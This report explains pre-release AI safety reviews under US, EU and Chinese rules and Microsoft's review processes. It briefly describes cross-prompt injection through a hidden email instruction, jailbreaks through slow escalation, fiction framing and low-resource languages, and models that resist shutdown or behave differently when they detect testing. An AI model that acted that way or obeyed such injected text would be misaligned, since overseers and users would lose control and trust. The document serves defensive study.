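# How Cloud and AI Model Providers Review AI Systems Before Release

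## What a pre-release review is and which rules shape it

A pre-release review is the set of checks a company requires an AI model or product to pass before outsiders can use it. Staff test the system for harmful behaviour, add protections where they find problems, and give the results to someone who can approve the release. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their reviews, though the level of detail varies widely. Companies designed most of these procedures themselves. China requires a government filing before many public AI services can launch. Elsewhere, the law mainly requires developers to publish their procedures and follow them.

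### The layers of an AI product

An AI product usually has three layers, and a different company may own each. The model is the bottom layer, a trained system that takes in text or images and produces an output. The middle layer is a platform service, which a cloud company uses to rent the model to customers along with content filters, access controls and tools for adapting the model to a customer's own data. The top layer is the application people open, such as a chat assistant or a program that ranks job applicants.

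People who review a model can measure its abilities, but they don't know what customers will use it for. A hospital might use a model to book appointments, while a software firm lets the same model run commands on its servers. Reviewers of an application know its use, but they can rarely inspect the model's training or weights (the numbers in the model that training adjusts). Adapting a model on a platform can also weaken the refusals its developer trained into it, and an application with access to someone's email can do damage that a plain chat window can't. Passing review at one layer (model, platform or application) is therefore only weak evidence about the next. Cloud companies face a further complication because they offer both first-party models, which they built, and third-party models, which others built.

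### Everyday risks and severe risks

Many companies divide AI risks between two sets of rules. A responsible AI framework applies to all of a company's AI products and covers risks such as unfairness, privacy loss, harmful content and unsafe use. A separate frontier safety framework covers severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks.

A reviewer can check whether a program that ranks job applicants scores women below equally qualified men by giving it matched applications and comparing the scores. If it does, the remedy might be to retrain the model, to put a recruiter in charge of the decision, or to refuse to sell the program for hiring. Whether a model does harm depends largely on how it is used, and the same model could be harmless in a recipe app.

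Now suppose the underlying model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The seller's intended use hardly matters, because anyone with access can ask for that help. Reviewers therefore try to measure the ability itself. The framework sets a capability threshold in advance, which is a described level of dangerous ability. If a model reaches it, the developer must add further safeguards or hold back the release. The two frameworks overlap, since a model that writes scam emails and one that breaks into a power grid are both cyber risks, but most of the outside rules below concern only severe risks.

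### The usual sequence

Most reviews follow roughly the same steps. Staff list the plausible risks, then test for them. Some tests are automated question sets, and others are red teaming, in which people or tools try to make the system behave harmfully. For a few severe risks, a company may run an uplift study, a controlled trial that compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Testers looking for dangerous abilities often use a version of the model without refusal training, because they want to know what the model could do for someone who steals it or gets around its refusals.

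If the results come near a threshold, the company adds safeguards, which are any measures that lower risk, such as refusal training, filters, access limits or protection of the weights. Staff then test again, this time attacking the safeguards. Some companies write a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable for a stated use. A named person or body then approves the release, a step called sign-off. The company publishes a model card or system card, which describes the model's abilities, limits and test results. After release, it monitors for misuse and for failures the tests missed.

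The earlier round of testing measures what the model can do, and the later round measures how well its safeguards hold. If a company publishes only the later results, readers cannot tell whether the model lacks a capability or the safeguards are blocking it.

### Two voluntary standards

Two general standards sit behind many corporate frameworks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and organises the work into four functions:

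- **Govern** covers the policies, roles and lines of responsibility. It runs through the other three.
- **Map** means setting out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** is the testing and analysis of the risks that mapping turned up.
- **Manage** means deciding which risks to act on and how, including whether the system should go ahead at all, and watching it afterwards.

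For the hiring program, a company would identify rejected applicants as people the system can harm (mapping), compare scores between groups (measuring), and decide whether the gap is small enough to launch (managing). It would already have chosen who makes that decision (governing). NIST doesn't set a passing score, so two companies can both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

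Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It describes an AI management system, which consists of the policies, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and corrections that an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor checks that this system exists and operates within a stated scope, which may cover only some of the company's services. The auditor does not test models for dangerous abilities, and the certificate does not mean that any particular product is safe, fair or fit for release.

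Both standards have some legal relevance in California, which now requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to align their frameworks with ISO/IEC 42001 or with NIST AI 600-1, the agency's companion document on generative AI.

### The Seoul commitments

Four sets of outside rules bear most directly on the release of advanced models, and none requires anyone outside the company to approve a release. The oldest is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signers. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Alibaba.

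Each signer promised to publish a safety framework, assess severe risks before release, and define the threshold at which such a risk becomes intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below that threshold. That last promise is stricter than anything in the American state laws that followed. But each company sets the threshold itself and judges whether a model has crossed it. The commitments were still voluntary in December 2026, and no authority can penalise a signer that breaks them.

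### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turned part of this into law. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

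California requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and reviews all of this when deciding whether to deploy. Each company chooses its own thresholds and tests and must then comply with its framework, so a lax framework is easier to obey than a strict one. Companies may change the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

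The law's idea of risk is narrow. A "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

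SB 53 concerns frontier safety frameworks, not responsible AI frameworks, so the biased hiring program falls well outside its scope. Other laws may apply to the program.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. Because developers can wait until launch day to publish, outsiders have no guaranteed chance to read the report and object before release. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

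Some duties apply before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of a model. After release, every frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. These requirements have applied since January 1, 2026, and the National Law Review puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Public summaries of reported incidents are due to begin in 2027.

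### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to be more like California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended act has the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and almost the same list of contents for the framework, which must explain "in detail" how the developer handles each item. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework.

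Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but contains no test results. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the state does not judge the model before accepting the statement.

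The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so its duties were not yet binding in December 2026, though most of the systems for administering and enforcing it were in place. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state opened its registration portal on November 10 and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later.

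### Who falls outside the state laws

For cloud companies, the most important limit is the definition of a developer. Companies that only host, license or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A cloud provider therefore has duties under the act for a large model it trained, but not for a rival's model that it only sells. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have put obligations on operators of computing clusters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

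Outside estimates are also a weak guide to which companies the state laws cover, because developers seldom disclose their computing totals. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and CSIS concluded that the laws would in practice cover just those two companies. That seems too narrow, since by November Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) named Anthropic alongside OpenAI among the companies that must register.

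According to CSIS, drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped the requirement, in New York after fierce opposition. Both laws still require companies to disclose how far outsiders were involved. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which starts in 2027 and makes third-party evaluation mandatory, though that falls short of letting a regulator refuse a release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists these three laws as the frontier statutes that states have enacted.

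### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. It applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Basic duties on technical documentation and copyright start at around 10²³ operations. At 10²⁵, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act treats a model as posing "systemic risk", and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

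The Act defines these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. Under the code's safety chapter, a signer writes a framework, prepares a report on each systemic-risk model and sends both to the AI Office. The public may see only a summary, whereas California's disclosures are mainly for anyone who visits the company's website.

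The Code also goes further than California and New York on outside testing, requiring independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the provider cannot find qualified people. These exceptions are sizeable, and whether the first applies is open to argument when a company updates an existing model. The Code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which no American frontier law does. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

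The AI Office does not approve models before launch. The duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can fine providers and restrict or recall a model already on the market.

### Federal action in the United States

No federal law had overridden the state rules by early December 2026. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on funding for states with "onerous" ones, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

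The administration moved towards reviewing models itself after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, officials considered requiring companies to prove new models safe before release. The June order set up only a voluntary scheme, under which companies can give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. The agreements let government staff test a model but give no one the power to block its release.

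The US government does have older powers it can use to restrict AI models. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The restriction applied only to those models and did not create a general approval step.

Two drafts in Congress would change more. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block models it considers unsafe. Of the American measures discussed here, only the Senate draft would give someone outside the company a general power to stop a release, and Congress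 had not passed it.

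## Microsoft: product review, sensitive uses and frontier models

Microsoft works at all three layers of an AI product. It trains its own models under the name MAI, rents out models through a platform called Foundry, and sells applications such as the Copilot assistants. All the AI it builds falls under its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. Its most capable models must also go through its safety framework, the Frontier Governance Framework. Microsoft has published a fair amount about how these two processes work and much less about their results.

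### The rebuilt Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft wrote the first Standard in 2019 and revised it in 2022. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and later issued guidance on persistent memory, agents and other new features. (An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, often by operating other software.) More than 80 employees from over 30 teams have since rebuilt the whole document. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the new structure but contains few of the individual requirements.

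The Standard now has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. The new Deployer Chapter covers applications that another company built and Microsoft uses, either internally or in its websites and products. For example, Microsoft's HR staff would follow the Deployer Chapter if they used a CV-sorting tool bought from a vendor, but Microsoft engineers building the same tool would follow the Developer Chapter.

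A deployer usually knows less than the vendor about how the system works, so the Deployer Chapter starts with the vendor's documentation. Staff check what the vendor intended the application for, what its limits are, and whether Microsoft restricts that kind of use. If the use is restricted, it can't go ahead. Otherwise, staff assess what could go wrong in their own setting, add safeguards, and record the remaining risk and their reasons for proceeding.

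Microsoft sets core requirements and scenario requirements for the systems it builds. Every model, platform service or application must meet the core requirements for its layer, which follow NIST's functions of mapping, measuring and managing risk. Scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances, such as when the system is a frontier model, acts as an agent, or holds open-ended conversations with people.

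A new Sensitive Interactions Policy sets separate rules for conversation. It requires teams to use techniques that stop a system from behaving as if it were human, and to set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protections for young people. A companion chatbot that remembers its users would have to meet this policy as well as the core requirements for applications, while a tool that crops photographs would probably have to meet only the core requirements.

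This design lets Microsoft add a scenario for a new kind of product without rewriting everything else. But a team can miss a whole block of requirements if nobody notices that a scenario applies.

### How a product reaches its requirements

The first core requirement in the Developer Chapter is to "know" the technology. The team works out what the system can do, where people will use it, and whether either calls for extra assessment. An employee answers a few factual questions, and software then assigns the product a list of requirements. Microsoft recently revised the rules for assigning requirements and added quality checks on the results.

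Employees who aren't specialists can answer a factual question, such as "does this feature send messages for the user?", more reliably than "is this feature high-risk?" Both questions are illustrations, because Microsoft's report doesn't list the real ones. The method still depends on accurate answers, and on someone answering the questions again when a product gains new features. Microsoft doesn't report how often its quality checks find a product on the wrong list.

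A product's risk level also affects who red-teams it before launch. Microsoft explained in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that product teams generally do the manual red teaming of their own products unless the company has designated those products high-risk. Reviewers then look at the results as part of a launch readiness assessment. High-risk products go to the AI Red Team, a central group founded in 2018 that works independently of the product teams.

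The central group carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 1.5 times as many as in 2024. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the periods only partly overlap and one operation may cover several features. Even so, most products almost certainly launch without the central team having attacked them by hand.

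Automated tests fill some of the gap. In the method Microsoft described in 2025, one AI model talks to the product as a hostile user, and another grades the conversations. Staff compare some of the grades with human judgements and adjust the grader's instructions. This method allows far more tests than people could run. But Microsoft reports that its researchers have since found serious validity problems in common ways of using AI models as graders, so a good automated score is not strong evidence by itself.

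### Sensitive Uses review

Some products need a closer look from the Office of Responsible AI, the central office that runs Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program. A product triggers this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert system in a factory might; or
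- restrict or undermine human rights, as camera systems that discourage people from gathering in public might.

The program that ranks job applicants would trigger a review because it affects life opportunities. Foreseeable misuse counts too, so a team can't avoid review by saying the intended use is harmless.

Sensitive uses are distinct from restricted uses, which the Office limits in specific ways. Microsoft also asks teams to identify unsupported uses, which are foreseeable uses that they haven't designed or tested the system for, or that customers should avoid.

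The program handled more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, nearly a quarter of the just over 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features, including programs that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Nearly 30% involved custom systems for customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

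Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 450 cases it refused, delayed or changed, nor does it give such a count for the 2,500 generative AI reviews. It describes the larger group sometimes as releases it assessed and sometimes as cases that teams submitted for expert guidance. The totals therefore indicate the volume of work submitted, but not how demanding the reviews are. A low refusal rate could mean that reviewers are lenient or that teams fix problems early, and a count of required changes would help to distinguish the two. The detailed case studies in the report all ended in a release.

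The three criteria concern the consequences of a use, which can be hard to foresee when a capability is new. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI set up an Emerging Technologies program to study capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as memory and computer use. Its staff give product teams early guidance, some of which may later become core or scenario requirements. In the meantime, a team could launch a product under guidance that Microsoft has not yet made a requirement.

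### Copilot Cowork, from trigger to release

Copilot Cowork is an agent inside Microsoft 365, the company's office software. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Cowork might email a report to colleagues or rearrange a calendar.

Microsoft put Cowork through a Sensitive Uses review because of these agentic abilities. None of the three published criteria mentions agents, and Microsoft doesn't say which one Cowork met. The company may be treating some agents as sensitive because of what they can do, before anyone identifies a specific harmful use. That would be sensible for a product that acts across a person's email, files and calendar, but it would mean the public criteria don't cover everything Microsoft reviews.

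The reviewers worked with the AI Red Team and identified the main risks as harmful content, inaccurate or unreliable work, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and cross-prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a supplier's email might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's inbox to an outside address. The agent might follow them if it mistakes them for its user's instructions.

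The product team then built custom tests for these risks, including tests of whether Cowork kept to its assigned task and based its answers on relevant material. Microsoft reports that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" while performance held up. It gives no attack success rates and doesn't say what it compared the resistance with, so an outsider can't judge how often an attack still works.

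The team added several safeguards to those already in Microsoft 365. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original request. It treats outside material with caution and flags suspected prompt injections. It refuses to evaluate an employee's performance or profile people by protected characteristics. Its output carries a label saying AI helped produce it.

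Cowork also has no more access than its user, which limits the damage from a mistake or a successful attack. This offers less protection when the user is a finance director who can open most of the company's accounts. Under the exception to the approval rule, a user can authorise a batch of emails at the start, and the emails may then go out without anyone checking each one.

Microsoft released Cowork in late March 2026 through its Frontier program, which let the team collect feedback from a limited group. It made the agent generally available in June, with an application card describing its abilities, limits and intended uses. The phased launch gave Microsoft about three months to find problems that its tests had missed. The case study doesn't report what Microsoft found or who approved either release.

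Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's records and data from wearable devices, also had a Sensitive Uses review. One risk the team identified was that people leave out important details. Someone asking about calf pain may not mention a recent long flight, which would make a blood clot more likely. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries took part in evaluations. The team then opened the service to a selected group of American adults in May 2026.

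### The MAI-Image tests

Microsoft published a more detailed account of how it changed safeguards in response to tests of its MAI-Image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. The team first tested MAI-Image-1 without outside filters and found that it could produce some harmful pictures, especially when testers used jailbreaks. The team then turned on filters for prompts and finished images and attacked the system again. It added further detectors for borderline pictures that still got through, then checked the result on a public benchmark.

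A final review focused on child safety. A prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children even though the user hadn't asked for them. The team made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would block some harmless images, because they considered letting harmful ones through much worse.

MAI-Image-2 used the same basic filters. Staff reviewed more than 2,000 of its pictures and found very few that might be harmful, all of them ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. They rated the risk low. Before offering the model on Foundry, Microsoft ran another set of central tests and added stricter filters for images of children.

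Microsoft gives almost no rates for the tests, with or without filters. It says the raw model made "a limited set" of harmful images, but readers can't calculate how much the filters reduced that number.

Products also fail after review. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to read files without leaving an entry in the log that shows customers who opened them. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. In 2025 its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Many submissions turned out not to describe vulnerabilities, so these numbers aren't a failure rate, but they show why Microsoft continues testing and monitoring after launch.

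### Which models the frontier framework covers

The second route begins with Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025 and revised a year later to fit the new American and European laws. Microsoft uses it to track five dangerous capabilities:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- advanced autonomy, meaning the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research;
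- loss of control, where a model undermines people's ability to direct, change or shut it down; and
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale.

Microsoft screens any model that counts as a frontier model under an applicable law, such as the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The European threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations is the lowest of the three, so it will probably determine whether Microsoft screens a model in most cases.

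Microsoft also screens its own and other companies' models after substantial fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the base model. If another company hasn't disclosed how much computing its base model took, Microsoft sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

That is a high bar, because fine-tuning normally takes a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model. Even a short run on the right data can weaken a model's refusals or improve it at a specialised task. For models that have already had a full assessment, Microsoft partly addresses this by requiring another when fine-tuning might significantly affect a tracked capability. Models that never had a full assessment have less protection against the same change.

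### Screening with general benchmarks

Microsoft calls its screening a "leading indicator assessment". Staff don't begin by asking the model to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. They run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, for general abilities that a dangerous model would probably need:

- general reasoning;
- scientific and mathematical reasoning;
- reasoning over long documents;
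- spatial understanding;
- autonomy, planning and the use of tools; and
- advanced software engineering.

Microsoft runs the screening during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and again when that stage ends. It repeats the screening after post-training, which shapes the model's skills and behaviour, and before deployment. From then on, it must screen the model at least every six months, because better tools and prompting methods can make an existing model more capable. The early rounds let Microsoft pause development before it finishes a model it can't safely release.

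A benchmark must be hard enough to tell strong models apart, so the best models should typically score below 70%. It must also have enough questions to even out random variation in the answers. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, would fail the difficulty requirement because Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 scores 97% on it. Microsoft will have to keep replacing its tests as models improve, which makes results from different years harder to compare.

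If a model shows "frontier capabilities" on these tests, it gets a full assessment. The framework gives no public score that triggers this step, so two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model needs the full assessment. Outsiders cannot check Microsoft's decision.

The screening saves effort because a full assessment requires specialists, adversarial testing and sometimes extra training to bring out a model's abilities, while many of Microsoft's models are small and designed to be fast and cheap. General ability is also a reasonable first clue to whether a model has dangerous abilities. A model that loses track of a ten-step plan is unlikely to carry out a complex cyberattack alone, and one that can't follow a scientific argument won't be much help to an expert designing a new pathogen.

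The clue is weaker for specialised models. A model can be unusually good at finding software flaws and still get ordinary scores on tests of spatial understanding or long documents. Microsoft already sells models for this kind of work. In November 2026 it released MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGymE2E cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Microsoft built the model for defence, but attackers can also benefit from finding flaws. A specialised model that stays below the legal computing thresholds may never be screened under the framework, although the product route still applies to it.

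General benchmarks are also poor evidence about manipulation. A model's score on a mathematics test is little help in predicting whether it can wear down a lonely person's judgement over weeks of conversation, or whether it would resist being shut down.

Microsoft has acknowledged some of these limits. It wrote in its 2025 report that many widely used benchmarks translate badly to real-world settings and that tests are advancing more slowly than the systems they measure. In the framework, Microsoft argues that general benchmarks are currently the most useful early signal. It says it intends to test more directly for the tracked capabilities as evaluation methods mature, but gives no date. In the meantime, it could reasonably add a few short cyber and biology tests to the screening without waiting to replace the general benchmarks completely.

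### The full assessment and the four risk levels

Microsoft gives a model that shows frontier capabilities a "deeper capability assessment". Staff use adversarial and systematic tests to look for dangerous abilities directly. They record their assumptions, their methods and any doubts about whether the tests are valid.

They also try to get the best performance from the model. They may fine-tune it for the task, connect it to useful tools or have several copies work together. The effort should match the resources a real attacker could have. A model that fails when someone types a simple question might succeed after a well-funded group works on it for a month, and testing only the simple question would miss that.

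Outside experts may run tests or review Microsoft's work, but they have no vote on release. Internal experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve them. Microsoft reports that over the past year it worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks. Its partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute includes research on how to test dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

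Staff then give the model a separate rating for each tracked capability. The table puts the cyber and autonomy levels in plain words.

| Risk level | Offensive cyber operations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Can find public information about cyber threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as programming jobs that take a person less than an hour |
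| Medium | Helps an unskilled person with simple phishing or impersonation by automating parts of the planning, but not the attack itself | Completes tasks that take a person a few hours but needs help when something complicated goes wrong |
| High | Gives someone of low to medium skill real help with a highly disruptive attack, for instance by finding unknown software flaws | Does several days' worth of varied work and recovers from complicated errors, or handles most programming at an expert's level |
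| Critical | Gives an unskilled person real help in finding and exploiting major flaws, or lets well-funded experts defeat strongly protected targets in new ways | Runs the whole process of AI research and development for a fraction of the cost of human labour |

The levels for weapons also depend on whom the model helps. A model is rated medium if it gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat. It is rated high if it meaningfully helps the same expert with a new threat, or if it helps someone with an ordinary science education enough that they can make a known threat. It is rated critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known threat much easier for an unskilled person to make.

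Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium risk under its normal product rules. Models rated high or critical require more review and more safeguards. Microsoft defines these ratings with written descriptions rather than numerical limits because it considers the science of testing too immature for anything more rigid.

The descriptions of medium and high risk leave gaps at the point where the release decision changes. A model that completes a full day's work alone falls between "a few hours" and "multiple days". It could be rated medium, which permits release, or high, which requires further work first. Similarly, a model that carries out a moderately harmful cyberattack exceeds the medium description, but the attack may not be "highly disruptive". The framework includes no instruction for assessors to choose the higher level when they are unsure.

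Assessors can also consider how much the model adds to tools that people already have, including models whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for a decision about one release, because withholding information that is freely available elsewhere protects nobody. The weakness is that as public models become more dangerous, a new model with the same abilities as an earlier one adds less and could get a lower rating.

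### Tracked risks with no thresholds

Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the framework in 2026, but the framework does not describe the four levels for either. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them before release and how much risk to accept.

Staff can look for signs of manipulation, but they have no published standard for rating a model "high", so there is no defined point at which extra safeguards become compulsory. Microsoft separately bans customers from using its generative AI services to manipulate people, which helps after release but doesn't measure what the model can do.

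Microsoft's transparency report describes the revision as an update "to address loss of control risks", which makes the framework sound more complete than it is. The report also says that the 2026 changes don't reflect a shift in operational policy. So the additions look mainly like a commitment to study these risks, prompted in part by new laws.

Risks such as loss of control are difficult to test for. Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, so a model that behaves well in a test might behave worse in use. Publishing precise thresholds would be misleading until a test can support them, but Microsoft could still say what it will do in the meantime if testers find worrying behaviour.

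### Retesting and approval

Safeguards under the framework include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, watching for abuse and giving early access only to trusted users. Security comes first, and a model with a high rating needs protection against most cybercrime groups and dishonest insiders, with encrypted weights and tight limits on who can access them. Microsoft acknowledges that security practices for critical models need further work.

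Staff then test the model again. Its ratings must fall to low or medium, and if they don't, staff add more safeguards. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't reduce enough.

A model may still have a dangerous ability after safeguards lower its rating, so the lower rating is only as reliable as the safeguards and security behind it.

The results of both rounds go to the Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, "or their delegates", with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation must argue that:

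1. safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk;
2. the model's added benefits outweigh any residual risk; and
3. the safeguards and documentation will allow a secure and trustworthy deployment.

The officers or delegates make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to discover everything the model could do. This check matters because weak testing is the easiest way to get a low rating.

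The recommendation resembles a safety case, although Microsoft doesn't use that name. Its second part is the hardest to assess because the framework contains no method for weighing benefits such as faster programming against a small chance of a catastrophe. A company with a product ready to sell also has an incentive to give the benefits too much weight.

The words "or their delegates" weaken accountability. Microsoft doesn't name the officers in the framework, say how senior a delegate must be, or bar a delegate from the business that built the model. Microsoft president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott lead a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings, but the company doesn't say whether the two of them make these decisions. The framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, which could catch a careless approval, though probably after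 the fact.

### What Microsoft published about MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 is a general-purpose reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before it answers. Microsoft AI, the division that builds the MAI models, offered it to selected customers in June 2026. A public preview followed in August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026).

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains no risk ratings and doesn't mention the Frontier Governance Framework. It refers readers to a technical report for safety results. Several fields, including the acceptable use policy and supported languages, contain only a note that the provider hasn't supplied the information. The later Foundry listing, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes uses to avoid more fully but also has no risk ratings under the framework.

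Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a lot of safety testing. Red teamers worked through more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories, usually over five to ten turns of conversation. The model often complied when a request escalated slowly from a harmless beginning or when a user presented it as fiction. The developers used these findings in further training, and by the end attacks succeeded about 22% less often across the main problem categories. If that is a relative drop, the success rate was still nearly four-fifths of its starting level, which the report doesn't give.

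Automated tests used about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. Simple prompts worked 4.4% of the time. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies worked 26.8% of the time, similar to the rates for leading OpenAI and Anthropic models that Microsoft AI also tested.

Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside firms tested the model separately. Among other things, they found that the model reliably refused to provide some content in English but would provide it in Yoruba, Khmer and several other languages. The developers added training data in those languages and closed much of the gap.

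These tests measure what the model agrees to do. Microsoft AI says structured tests of dangerous capabilities, including uplift studies, were "out of scope for this release". The published results therefore can't show how much the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack once someone gets past its refusals, which adaptive jailbreaks did more than a quarter of the time.

The product side also has gaps. Microsoft lists agentic risks among the main concerns for this model, yet its internal red teaming did not cover agents' use of tools. In the Foundry listing, Microsoft warns that it hasn't evaluated the model for fully autonomous work with untrusted material. The warning is useful, but it leaves much of the remaining testing to customers.

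MAI-Thinking-1 may fall outside the frontier framework. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying the parameters active at each step by the amount of training text, measured in word fragments called tokens, and then by six. The model has about 34.7 billion active parameters and learned from 33.55 trillion tokens before its final stage of training, which gives roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations, a little below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, that followed, which could have raised the total. Microsoft may instead have screened the model and found nothing that required a full assessment. Its published safety results don't show which explanation is right.

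A larger model, MAI-Base-2, may be a clearer case. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told staff in October 2026 that the newly trained model was stronger than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's coverage. MAI-Base-2 has 80 billion active parameters. If Microsoft trained it on as much text as its predecessor, training would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, comfortably above the European threshold. In that case, the framework would have required screening during and after pre-training, and Microsoft would have to publish a risk classification if the model went on to a full assessment and release.

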